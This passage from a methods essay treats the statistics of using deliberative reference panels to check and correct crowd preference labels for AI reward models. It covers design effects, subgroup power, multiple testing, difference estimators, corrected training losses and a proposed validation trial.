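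*Cognitive behavioral treatment for depressed adolescents*, a trial of a group course, offers a rough analogue. Its groups averaged 6.5 people, and the within-group correlations ranged from 0.012 to 0.099, giving design effects of up to 1.55. The researchers ignored the clustering because the design effects were below the conventional threshold of 2, but a design effect of 1.55 makes standard errors 24% larger, which is too much to ignore in a panel study. The trial measured symptoms such as depression, and opinions that a group has just argued about may converge more. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, opinions within groups of three moved closer together during discussion.

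Ratings that people give before they meet avoid the penalty if organisers assign people to groups at random, because nobody in the group has influenced anyone else yet. STELA grouped people by community, so members of a group may have had similar views from the start. The penalty still applies to the change in ratings from before to after discussion, because that change includes the effects of the group's session.

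### Why more items can't replace groups

A developer usually cares less about one item than about a general tendency, such as whether the crowd favours one-sided replies more than the panel does. Analysts can estimate this by averaging the gap over many items. If all R panel members, in G groups, judge all I items, the variance of the average gap is

variance = item/I + rater/R + group/G + residual/(I × R)

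The item term reflects how much the true gap varies from item to item. The rater term covers each person's general leanings, and the group term covers leanings that members of a group come to share. The residual covers everything else, such as one person's reaction to one reply. A fuller formula would add a term for a group's reaction to a particular item.

Adding items shrinks the item and residual terms but does not change the rater or group terms. Suppose the variances are 0.02 for items, 0.03 for raters, 0.02 for groups and 0.15 for the residual. These values are invented, but they give an intraclass correlation of 0.1 on a single item, as before. The table shows the smallest average gap that a panel could detect with 80% power.

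| Items | 8 groups (44 people) | 52 groups (286 people) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21 points | 14 points |
| 100 | 16 points | 7 points |
| 1,000 | 16 points | 6 points |

With eight groups, no number of items can bring the detectable gap below about 16 points, and eight groups couldn't discuss 1,000 items anyway. The 52 groups can detect a smaller gap with only ten items.

Analysts need the item term only if the developer wants to generalise beyond the ten items in the test. They need the group term either way, because a benchmark should apply to more than the groups that happened to meet.

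### Many raters or many items

Organisers with a fixed number of judgments to collect must choose between more items and more people per item. If they only want the average gap, and each judgment comes from a different person, it is best to use as many items as possible. Measuring the gap on each item takes more people per item. If the population is evenly split between two options, the share of ten randomly chosen people who prefer one of them will differ from 50% by 12 points on average, so a crowd that agreed perfectly with the population would appear to disagree on almost every item.

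Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) studied a similar choice in tests that use human ratings to compare two AI models. In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, they simulated human ratings from statistical distributions fitted to real datasets. They also simulated one model that answered exactly as the humans did and another that was slightly off, then checked how often a significance test detected the difference. Five to ten ratings per item were too few for many common measures. With 1,000 items, the test needed at least 25 raters per item when it measured the average distance between the models' and the humans' mean ratings. When it instead counted the items on which each model came closer to the humans, adding items helped more than adding raters.

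*Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) extended this work to ratings in categories, such as safe or unsafe. The table shows the smallest number of judgments that distinguished the two models on three of the datasets when the worse model's answers were 30% noise. Accuracy is how often a model's most common answer matches the most common human answer. Total variation compares the full distributions of answers, and with two options it is twice the gap in shares.

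| Dataset | Accuracy | Total variation |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 judgments, 1 per item | 1,000 judgments, 120 per item |
| DICES (chatbot safety) | 1,000 judgments, 1 per item | 500 judgments, 80 per item |
| D3code (offensive comments) | 2,500 judgments, 2 per item | 1,000 judgments, 140 per item |

Extra raters didn't help accuracy because they made both models' majority answers more reliable, which let the worse model catch up. They did help total variation, the measure closest to a comparison of crowd and panel shares. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026), by two of the researchers, recommends collecting more items to check majority answers and more raters to capture the range of opinion. It puts the total needed at about 1,000 judgments if the balance between items and raters is right.

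Those figures don't transfer directly to a panel. At 120 judgments per item, 1,000 judgments cover only about eight items. That can be enough in a simulation that makes one model worse in the same way on every item. But a crowd may disagree with a panel on political questions and agree with it on medical ones, and eight items could easily miss this. The best number of raters also depended on the type of analysis. For total variation on the same three datasets, the confidence intervals were narrowest with only five to seven raters per item.

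Both studies also treated every rating as if it came from a new person. But one rater judges many items and brings the same habits to each, which the rater term in the variance formula represents. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) corrected this by resampling whole raters from real datasets, so that each person's answers stayed together. On DICES, the best number of raters per item for comparing average distances rose from 40 to 100. On the toxic comments, where the same raters had labelled batches of 20, the number of judgments needed to compare accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500.

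Smaller differences were even harder to detect. When the researchers randomly altered 20% of the worse model's answers instead of 30%, 25,000 judgments were enough to compare accuracy on DICES if they ignored who had given each answer, but even 50,000 were not enough if they kept track of the raters. The figures for the toxic comments may be too low, because each comment had only five raters to resample. When Pandita and colleagues cut DICES to five raters, its results began to look like those from the toxic comments.

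Some tasks need very few raters per item. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) paid crowdworkers $0.004 per rating to check whether explanations of parts of a neural network were accurate. For most budgets, one or two raters per input gave the lowest expected error. Those ratings were used only to score explanations, so the spread of opinion among raters did not matter in itself, whereas a reference panel on contested replies exists to measure that spread.

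### Small subgroups

Organisers often want to know whether the crowd misrepresents particular groups, but a panel that is large enough overall may include only a few people from each. For example, in *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) planned to recruit 120 Americans, or about ten for each of the 12 combinations of three age groups and four racial or ethnic groups. They recruited 123 and later removed 19 for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. Of the remaining 104, 13 were multiracial and fell outside the planned groups, which left an average of seven or eight people per combination.

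Every rater judged all 350 conversations, far more than raters judge in most datasets. But on a single conversation, ten people can detect a difference from a known share only if it is at least about 44 percentage points, and a comparison between two groups of ten can detect only a gap of at least about 63 points.

*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) discusses one of these conversations, in which a user proposes to look for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully says it will be there when the user returns. Of the 23 Black raters, 70% called this unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 white raters. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 2% of the time, or in around seven of 350 conversations. The history of violence against Black Americans makes this gap easy to believe, but if analysts had picked out this conversation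 after seeing the ratings, its numbers alone would not be enough to show a real difference.

Homan and colleagues used multilevel models to get more out of small groups. Their data combined DICES with earlier ratings, for a total of 252 raters and 1,340 conversations. A multilevel model estimates how much people, conversations and demographic groups vary, all at once. It then pulls the estimate for each small group towards what the rest of the data would predict, which statisticians call borrowing strength. In the simplest case,

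estimate = w × group's average + (1 − w) × overall average

where w = V / (V + s²/n), V is the variance between groups, s² is the variance between people within a group, and n is the group's size. Suppose that 50% of all raters prefer reply A, but seven of the ten people in one group do. If groups typically differ by about 10 points, V is 0.01, and s² is about 0.25. The weight w is then 0.29, and the estimate for the group is 56% rather than 70%. With 100 people in the group, w would be 0.8 and the estimate 66%.

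This reduces false alarms, but it makes a small group with truly unusual views look more ordinary than it is. The study reports that Indigenous raters were particularly sensitive to how harmful a conversation was, and that education affected their ratings differently from other people's. Only ten raters were Indigenous. They each gave enough ratings to show precisely how those ten people rate, but a different ten might have rated differently.

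*GRASP* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2023) tests whether differences between groups of raters could be due to chance. It divides the agreement among a group's members by their agreement with outsiders, the same ratio that Rastogi and colleagues later reported for images. It then randomly reassigns the raters' demographic profiles and recalculates the ratio, repeating this many times. If few of the ratios from the shuffled profiles are as extreme as the real one, the difference probably isn't due to chance. Each rater's answers stay together, so the test doesn't wrongly assume that those answers are independent of each other.

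When participants have deliberated together, the shuffle has to move whole discussion groups, because members of a group have influenced one another. STELA held two discussions per community, so a comparison of two communities would have four groups, and there are only six ways to assign two groups to each community. Even the most extreme result would have a one in six chance of arising at random, so the test could never reach significance at the 5% level.

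### Testing many items at once

A developer who tests 200 items separately at the 5% level should expect about ten significant gaps even if the crowd and the panel agree on everything. The strictest common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, so a gap counts as significant only if chance would produce one that large at most 0.025% of the time. In the formula for panel size, 1.96 rises to 3.66, and the number of independent judgments needed to detect a 10-point gap on an item rises from 196 to about 507. With discussion groups of 5.5 and a correlation of 0.1 within groups, the panel needs 735 people in 134 groups.

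The Benjamini-Hochberg method is less strict because it allows some false alarms and limits their expected share among the gaps it flags. Analysts rank the 200 results from the least to the most likely to have arisen by chance. They find the last result whose probability is below 5% × rank/200, then flag it and every result before it. For example, if the last such result is the 40th, with a probability just under 1%, they flag all 40 and should expect no more than about two false alarms.

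Prabhakaran and colleagues note that experts disagree about how to correct for multiple tests, since strict corrections can hide real effects. They report which results are significant without correction and which remain significant after the Benjamini-Hochberg correction. A developer who plans to fix labels could use the uncorrected list to decide what to investigate, but should only act on gaps that remain significant after correction or reappear with a new panel. Naming one main test in advance, such as the average gap on political items, also helps because a single test needs no correction.

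### Showing that the crowd and the panel agree

If a test finds no significant gap, the crowd may agree with the panel, or the panel may be too small to detect a difference. Suppose the crowd's share for reply A is 60%, and the share in a panel equivalent to 30 independent people is 47%. The 13-point gap isn't significant, but its 95% confidence interval runs from a 5-point gap in the opposite direction to a 31-point gap. The result therefore doesn't show that the labels are sound, because they could still be off by 31 points.

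An equivalence test requires positive evidence of agreement. Before collecting data, the developer decides the largest gap that would not matter, say 10 points either way. The test supports agreement only if the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies within those limits. (This is the same as running two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one against each limit.) In the example, the interval is far too wide.

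If the true gap is zero and opinion is near 50%, about 214 independent judgments give an 80% chance of showing agreement to within 10 points. Group discussion raises this to 311, on the same assumptions as before. If the true gap is 5 points, the developer needs about 618 independent judgments, because the gap is then only 5 points below the limit.

The developer also has to justify the limit. A 10-point gap may not matter when 85% of the crowd prefers reply A, but it would reverse the majority if the crowd is split 52 to 48.

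As Homan and colleagues point out, none of these calculations accounts for selection bias. An unrepresentative panel of 10,000 people could therefore easily pass an equivalence test.

### Finding concerns instead of counting them

Qualitative researchers would reply that most of this misses the purpose of small groups, which is to understand people's concerns in depth. Bergman and colleagues chose focus groups for that reason and did not try to estimate how many people shared the concerns. One woman's remark is enough to show that a reply about the gender pay gap leaves out women who can't or don't want to have children. A participant in an African American group criticised a reply on unequal access to computers because it left out the poorer services that states provide to Black schools. A developer can check crowd labels for these omissions without knowing what share of people would object.

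For this purpose, the relevant number is the chance that somebody in the room holds the concern. If a share s of the population holds it, and the organisers draw n people at random, the chance is

1 − (1 − s)^n

If 5% of people hold a concern, a sample of 11 people has a 43% chance of including at least one person who holds it, and a sample of 44 has a 90% chance. A 95% chance requires 59 people, or 299 if only 1% hold the concern.

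All of these figures hold only if everyone who has the concern speaks up. If only half would, the chance of hearing it falls to 24% with 11 people and 67% with 44. A private survey before the discussion, like STELA's, helps because it lets people raise a concern without an audience.

Recruiting from affected communities can do more to reveal objections than recruiting more people overall. Suppose that 30% of Latino Americans would object to a certain phrase, but only 5% of all Americans would. A random sample of nine Latino Americans, the number of Latino participants in STELA, would include at least one objector 96% of the time, compared with 37% for nine people drawn at random from the general public. STELA's participants were volunteers rather than a random sample, so these percentages are only a guide.

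Small groups are therefore well suited to discovering what a comparison should look for, but less suited to ruling concerns out. If none of 44 randomly chosen people raises a concern, up to 6.6% of the population could still hold it, even if everyone who holds it would have raised it.

### Dividing a fixed budget

Suppose an organiser has $60,000 and already has plenty of crowd labels. Each discussion participant costs $150, as in STELA, and each group costs another $600 (a guess) for a moderator and staff, so a group of six costs $1,500. Someone who rates eight items alone in half an hour, at the same hourly rate, costs $37.50. The budget leaves out recruitment and analysis.

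The organiser first spends $6,000 on four groups, with 24 people in total, to find out what people object to. There is a 71% chance that at least one of the 24 has a concern held by 5% of the public. The organiser uses their remarks to choose the items, then spends the remaining $54,000 on the measurement, with newly recruited people.

The table compares three ways to spend it, using the same invented variances as before. Everyone judges eight items. The figures are the smallest gaps the panel could detect with 80% power.

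| Plan | Average gap after discussion | Average gap before discussion | Gap on one item before discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 groups, all with the same 8 items | 16 points | 15 points | 10 points |
| 36 groups sharing 72 items, 4 groups per item | 9 points | 6 points | 29 points |
| 18 groups and 720 people who rate alone, sharing 72 items | 12 points | 5 points | 15 points |

Giving every group the same eight items makes sense only if those particular items matter. If the claim is limited to them, the smallest average gap the comparison can detect after discussion falls from 16 points to about 8. For a general claim about the crowd's leanings, the organiser should spread the 36 groups over 72 items. This gives the most precise average after discussion but provides very little information about any single item.

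Replacing half of the groups with people who rate alone improves the average before discussion by only about a point, but it halves the smallest detectable gap on a single item. The people rating alone could also provide a control group for the same money if 360 of them rated their items twice, without deliberating, instead of 720 rating them once.

Because the variances are guesses, the organiser should estimate them from the first dozen or so measurement groups and revise the plan before anyone looks at the gap. For example, if the intraclass correlation is 0.2 rather than 0.1, the plan with 36 groups and 72 items could only detect an average gap after discussion of about 11 points or more, instead of 9.

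## Correcting labels and reward models with the reference

A panel can judge a few hundred items at most, while a crowd may already have labelled tens of thousands. A developer can combine their answers by using the panel's judgments on a small random sample to estimate how far off the crowd labels are.

### Correcting an average

Take 10,000 items, each with a one-sided reply and a balanced one. The crowd's majority chose the one-sided reply on 62% of them. The developer draws another 200 items at random from the same source, and both the crowd and the panel judge them. On these shared items, the crowd chooses the one-sided reply 130 times (65%) and the panel 115 times (57.5%). The correction is

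corrected average = crowd's average on the large set + average of (reference − crowd) on the shared items

The panel's figure is 7.5 points below the crowd's on the shared items, so the corrected figure is 62 − 7.5, or 54.5%. The panel's own 57.5% is also a fair estimate, but it depends more on which 200 items were drawn. The crowd's figure is 65% on those items and 62% on the large set, which suggests that the draw happened to include more items than usual that favour one-sided replies, and the formula corrects for this.

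Survey statisticians call this the difference estimator. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, adapted it for scientists who have a few careful measurements and many predictions from a machine-learning model. They traced the formula to survey sampling and extended the approach to medians and regression. Crowd labels can take the place of the model's predictions. With n shared items and N items in the large set, the 95% margin of error is

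margin = 1.96 × √(variance of (crowd − reference) / n + variance of crowd / N)

If the crowd and the panel differ on 19 of the 200 shared items (9.5%), the variance of the differences is 0.095 − 0.075², or about 0.089. The margin is then 4.3 points, compared with 6.9 points from the reference judgments alone. To reach 4.3 points without the crowd labels, the panel would have to judge about 520 items.

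More crowd labels would hardly help, since even an unlimited number would reduce the margin only to 4.1 points. Another 200 shared items would reduce it to 3.1.

The shared items must be a random sample, or the analysts must correct for how they chose them. Suppose political items make up 10% of the large set but half of the shared items, and the panel is 15 points below the crowd on political items and 2 points below it on the rest. The average difference on the shared items is 8.5 points, but the right correction for the large set is 0.1 × 15 + 0.9 × 2, or 3.3 points. Choosing new items as the results come in is even riskier. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most work applying these methods to AI evaluation assumes that earlier answers don't influence which items people judge next.

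### When crowd labels stop helping

The difference estimator works well only if the crowd and the panel usually agree. In the table, their averages stay at 62% and 54.5%, but how often they differ on individual items changes from row to row. The reference judgments alone would give a margin of 6.9 points in every row.

| Shared items on which they differ | Margin with the difference estimator | Margin with a tuned weight |
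|---|---|---|
| 9.5% | 4.3 points | 4.1 points |
| 20% | 6.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 35% | 8.2 points | 6.6 points |

When opinion is almost evenly split, using the crowd labels makes the estimate worse if the two groups differ on more than about a quarter of the items. Real preference data may be close to that limit, since the unassisted annotators for Skywork-Reward-V2 disagreed with the existing labels on 19% to 24% of items.

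*PPI++* (2023) deals with this by giving the crowd labels a weight, λ, chosen from the data:

estimate = reference average on shared items + λ × (crowd's average on the large set − crowd's average on shared items)

Setting λ to 1 gives the difference estimator, while setting it to 0 leaves out the crowd labels. In the worked example, the best λ is about 0.82, which gives an estimate of 55.0%. Tuning λ prevents the crowd labels from making the estimate much worse, but when they differ from the reference on 35% of items, they improve the margin by only 0.3 points.

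Panel errors make the panel and the crowd disagree more often. An error rate of 11.3%, as in the earlier example of two panels, would raise their disagreement rate from 9.5% to about 19%, and the margin from 4.3 to 5.9 points. The errors would also pull the corrected average about a point towards 50%, because majority verdicts on close items can go either way. Using the share of panel members who chose each reply instead of the majority verdict avoids this pull.

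Group discussion widens the margin again. Suppose 25 groups each judge eight of the shared items, and the differences within a group have a correlation of 0.1. The design effect is then 1.7, which raises the margin from 4.3 to 5.5 points, or to 7.7 if the panel also makes the errors just described. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas for the number of careful labels a study needs, and warns that treating predictions as careful labels leads to samples that are too small. A panel study would also have to include the design effect in this calculation.

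### Correcting items and features

A developer can't work out from a corrected average of 54.5% which labels to change, or how to shift the gap between replies A and B by −0.81, as the basic income example requires.

The most direct correction replaces the crowd's answer with the panel's on each shared item. This assumes the panel measured the item precisely, which takes many people. If 40% of a 20-member panel prefers A, the margin on the gap is about ±0.9, which is larger than the correction. Reducing it to ±0.2 would take about 400 independent people. The correction also covers only the items the panel judged, and it affects new prompts only if the reward model generalises from those items.

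Correcting a feature of the replies extends further. The developer measures how one-sided each reply is, for example from 0 to 1, and adjusts the reward:

corrected reward = crowd reward + c × one-sidedness

If A scores 1 and B scores 0, setting c to −0.81 makes the model match the panel on basic income. The developer would estimate c from many shared items by fitting a line between crowd and reference shares, as earlier.

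This assumes that the crowd overrates one-sidedness by the same amount on every question. STELA's participants made an exception for questions where the evidence strongly favours one side, which a single value of c can't account for. Suppose a user asks whether the Moon landings were faked, and one reply says plainly that they were real while the other gives both sides equal space. If 80% of the crowd prefers the plain reply, the correction cuts its predicted support to 64%. If only 65% prefer it, the correction ranks the falsely balanced reply higher.

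Correcting each topic separately would help, but each topic needs its own shared items. If the 200 items cover ten topics equally, the margin of error for each topic's difference is about 13 points, so an average difference of 7.5 points would often be indistinguishable from noise. A multilevel model could reduce the noise, as it does for small groups of raters.

### Correcting the training loss

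Developers can also apply the difference estimator to training itself, so that the model works out which features need correcting:

corrected loss = average loss with crowd labels on all items + average of (loss with reference label − loss with crowd label) on shared items

Angelopoulos and colleagues proved that their method gives valid confidence intervals for logistic regression. A Bradley-Terry model is a logistic regression if its reward is a weighted sum of fixed features. Their main proof doesn't cover large neural networks because it requires a convex loss, which has no false minima where training could get stuck.

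Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, added this correction to direct preference optimization. They wanted to correct labels from AI judges rather than a crowd. In their main experiments, they flipped 40% of the labels in existing preference data at random, then restored the true labels on a fifth of the items. The table shows how often a language model chose the trained model's output over a reference reply, at the lower of two randomness settings.

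| Training data | Summaries | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed labels, no correction | 65.0% | 55.3% |
| Mixed labels, corrected loss | 78.8% | 67.1% |
| True labels throughout | 80.4% | 68.0% |

These gains are large, but the errors were random flips, whereas a crowd's shared lean towards one-sided replies biases its labels in one direction. In another experiment, the cheap labels came from a small language model that agreed with a larger one on 62% of pairs. The correction raised the win rate from 72.3% to 79.1%, compared with 83.7% when the larger model supplied all the labels. This test is more realistic, though the larger model supplied both the "human" labels and the final verdicts.

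The main comparisons also leave out a model trained only on the 20% of items with true labels. When 40% of the cheap labels are wrong, the difference estimator would estimate an average less accurately than the reference alone, so the omitted model might have matched or beaten the corrected one.

*DeDPO* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) does include that comparison, for models that generate images. The dataset had 5,000 pairs of images, a quarter labeled by humans and the rest by AI. The scores below come from PickScore, software that predicts which images people will like.

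| Training data | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels on 1,250 pairs only | 21.76 | 22.57 |
| Corrected, with AI labels that matched people about 80% of the time | 21.91 | 22.83 |
| Corrected, with AI labels that matched people about 50% of the time | 21.90 | 22.57 |
| Human labels on all 5,000 pairs | 21.88 | 22.84 |

The SDXL results fit the theory, since the better AI labels helped and those no better than guesses added nothing. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, however, the labels no better than guesses helped almost as much as the better ones. They can't have contained much information about people's preferences, so some of the gain there probably came from another effect of the method on training.

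One such effect may be the extra weight on items with human labels. Pham and colleagues show that their corrected loss is equivalent to changing the target label on those items:

target = cheap label + (all items / shared items) × (reference label − cheap label)

In the worked example, the ratio is 10,200/200, or 51. If the crowd chose the one-sided reply (label 1) and the panel chose the balanced one (label 0), the target is 1 − 51, or −50. Pham and colleagues expect this large negative target to correct similar items too. But no finite gap minimises the loss for this target, so a flexible model could keep lowering its training loss by memorising the 19 items on which the groups differed. Early stopping and limits on the model's flexibility would reduce this risk.

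Pham and colleagues warn of another kind of overfitting. If the labeling model has trained on the human labels, it will reproduce them, and the measured differences between the two sets of labels will shrink to zero. A developer who uses a reward model to fill in missing crowd labels must therefore keep the reference judgments out of that model's training data.

A correction that works on the shared items may fail once the assistant changes, because the changed assistant will write replies unlike any that the panel judged. Xia and colleagues weight the human-labelled pairs by how likely the current model is to produce those replies. *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (2025) combines such weights with a model of people's preferences, so that each can offset errors in the other. Weights can't help with kinds of reply that are missing from the shared items.

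### Weighting raters by agreement with the panel

The developer can also give some raters' labels more weight than others. If raters make independent errors and each is equally accurate on every item, the best weight for a rater who agrees with the reference at rate p is ln(p / (1 − p)). A rater with 80% agreement gets a weight of 1.39, one with 60% gets 0.41, and one with 50% gets 0. Below 50%, the weight is negative, so the developer counts the rater's choices in reverse.

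Estimating these agreement rates takes more data than most raters provide. A rater who agrees with the panel on seven of ten shared items could have a true agreement rate from about 40% to 89%. The weights also assume that a rater who is reliable on one subject is reliable on others. To match the panel on basic income, the 40% of raters who chose B would each have to count 2.25 times as much as those who chose A, but their answer is no reason to give them the same extra weight on medical questions. If every rater favours one-sided replies, no set of positive weights can remove that bias.

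*Crowd-PrefRL* (Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern, 2024) estimates raters' reliability without a reference, by giving more weight to those whose choices fit the main pattern of agreement in the crowd. In simulated crowds of 7 to 15 people judging how simulated robots moved, this usually beat a majority vote, especially when raters' error rates varied widely. But the method assumes that most raters share the right goal. If most of the crowd prefers one-sided replies, raters who share the panel's preference for balance will get less weight. The same analysis can detect groups that consistently differ from the majority, so a developer could use it to decide whom to interview.

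Other ways of choosing raters don't use the panel's judgments on items either. Sana and colleagues tried sortition weights based on demographic traits, and Ghafouri and colleagues simulated filters based on consistency. Both could complement a correction that uses shared items, but neither measures whether it brought the labels closer to a panel's judgments.

### Training on the panel's rules

Instead of using the crowd labels, the developer could have a language model choose replies according to the panel's rules, as in Collective Constitutional AI, or score them on written criteria like CoVal's. This avoids the crowd's biases and scales to any number of new prompts. It works only if the rules cover each prompt and the model applies them as the panel intended. It fails when two rules conflict or when the panel never considered the subject.

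A developer can use both rules and corrections. The model's choices can serve as the cheap labels in the difference estimator, and the panel's own judgments on 200 items can correct the model's misreadings. If the rule-based labels differ from those judgments on 10% of items and the crowd labels differ on 25%, the rule-based labels are the better starting point.

### Minorities, overfitting and divided opinion

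Weighting raters by agreement with a panel's majority can reduce the influence of people whose experience differs from the majority's. Suppose a minority makes up 10% of the crowd and agrees with the panel on 60% of items, while everyone else agrees on 80%. The weights above would cut the minority's share of total influence from 10% to about 3%. Some of its disagreements may be the most useful labels in the dataset, such as objections to a slur that most panel members don't recognise.

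Developers can reduce this danger by comparing raters with panel members from the same group and limiting how far any rater's weight can fall. Correcting averages or features doesn't single out individual raters, but a majority's view of a feature can still override a minority's.

A small reference set also makes overfitting more likely, especially if the analyst tries many features of the replies. An analyst who can't choose the features in advance can use half of the shared items to find them and the other half to estimate the corrections. Buying more cheap labels won't make up for a small reference set. When Pham and colleagues kept about 1,200 human-labelled pairs and increased the number of AI-labelled pairs from about 3,000 to 98,000, the corrected model's PickScore stayed between 21.89 and 21.96.

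A third problem is that averages can hide disagreement between groups. The panel's 40% support for reply A might come from one half of the public at 70% and the other half at 10%. The gaps that fit the two halves are 0.85 and −2.20, so the corrected gap of −0.41 would fit neither half.

One remedy is to build a separate reward model for each group, or even each person. Blair, Larson and Law (2024), in *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment*, built individual models through conversation. In their first study, 21 people watched a simulated agent pick apples among its neighbours and explained whether it was behaving respectfully. A chatbot guessed what each person's judgment depended on and suggested other things to consider, such as whether the agent stole apples. People could then revise their answers. Nine others did a similar exercise about self-driving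 cars. Participants' definitions varied widely, and the individual models captured them more accurately than the baseline systems did.

Long interviews aren't practical for every user, and later work tries to learn from fewer answers. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) predicts the choices of one type of person from a few of that type's earlier choices. When a dataset doesn't record who belongs to which group, *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) learns a set of reward functions to cover the hidden groups.

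Separate models for each group need more reference judgments. If the 200 items and 10,000 crowd labels are split evenly among four groups, the margin of error for each group's corrected average is about 8.5 points, twice the margin for the full set. Someone must also decide what the assistant should do when the models conflict. At a minimum, developers can report the whole distribution, such as 40% overall and 10% to 70% by group, so that others can see the differences the average hides.

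### A decisive trial

A convincing trial would test whether a correction learned from one panel brings a reward model closer to the judgments of another. It could work as follows:

1. The organisers name the target population, the correction method and the main outcome in advance. A first panel judges at least 200 shared items drawn at random from the crowd's data.
2. The developers train the corrected model and the five comparison models below, several times each, from the same starting point.
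3. A second panel, recruited independently from the same population, judges fresh items with new prompts. Different people write its briefing and run its discussions. Some of the replies come from assistants trained with the competing reward models.
4. Analysts measure how closely each model's predictions match the second panel's shares, both overall and within topics and demographic groups. The second panel also judges some of the first panel's items, to show how much agreement is possible.

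| Comparison model | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Crowd labels only | Whether the correction helps |
| Reference judgments only | Whether the crowd labels add anything |
| Both sets of labels, simply mixed | Whether the correction beats adding more data |
| Crowd labels plus as many new ones as the panel's budget would buy | Whether the panel is worth its cost |
| The same correction with the panel's answers shuffled between items | Whether the gain comes from the panel's judgments or from a side effect of training |

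The second panel would have to be large. Suppose the corrected model picks the panel's favourite on 75% of fresh items, the crowd-only model does so on 70%, and exactly one of them does so on 15%. Detecting that difference with 80% power takes about 470 independent items, or about 800 with a design effect of 1.7. At eight items per group, 800 items would require 100 groups. The second panel alone would then cost $150,000 at the $1,500 per group assumed earlier.

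A corrected model that matched the first panel but not the second would have overfitted to the first. If the corrected model beat the crowd-only model but not the reference-only one, the developer could do without the crowd labels. If it did better overall but much worse for one group, that would be a reason not to use a single corrected model.

None of the studies described here included this trial. The closest, the sortition trial by Sana and colleagues, had no reference judgments on shared items and no second panel. Two other studies, by Xia and colleagues and by Pham and colleagues, tested the correction itself, but on AI-generated or artificially corrupted labels and without a deliberating panel.
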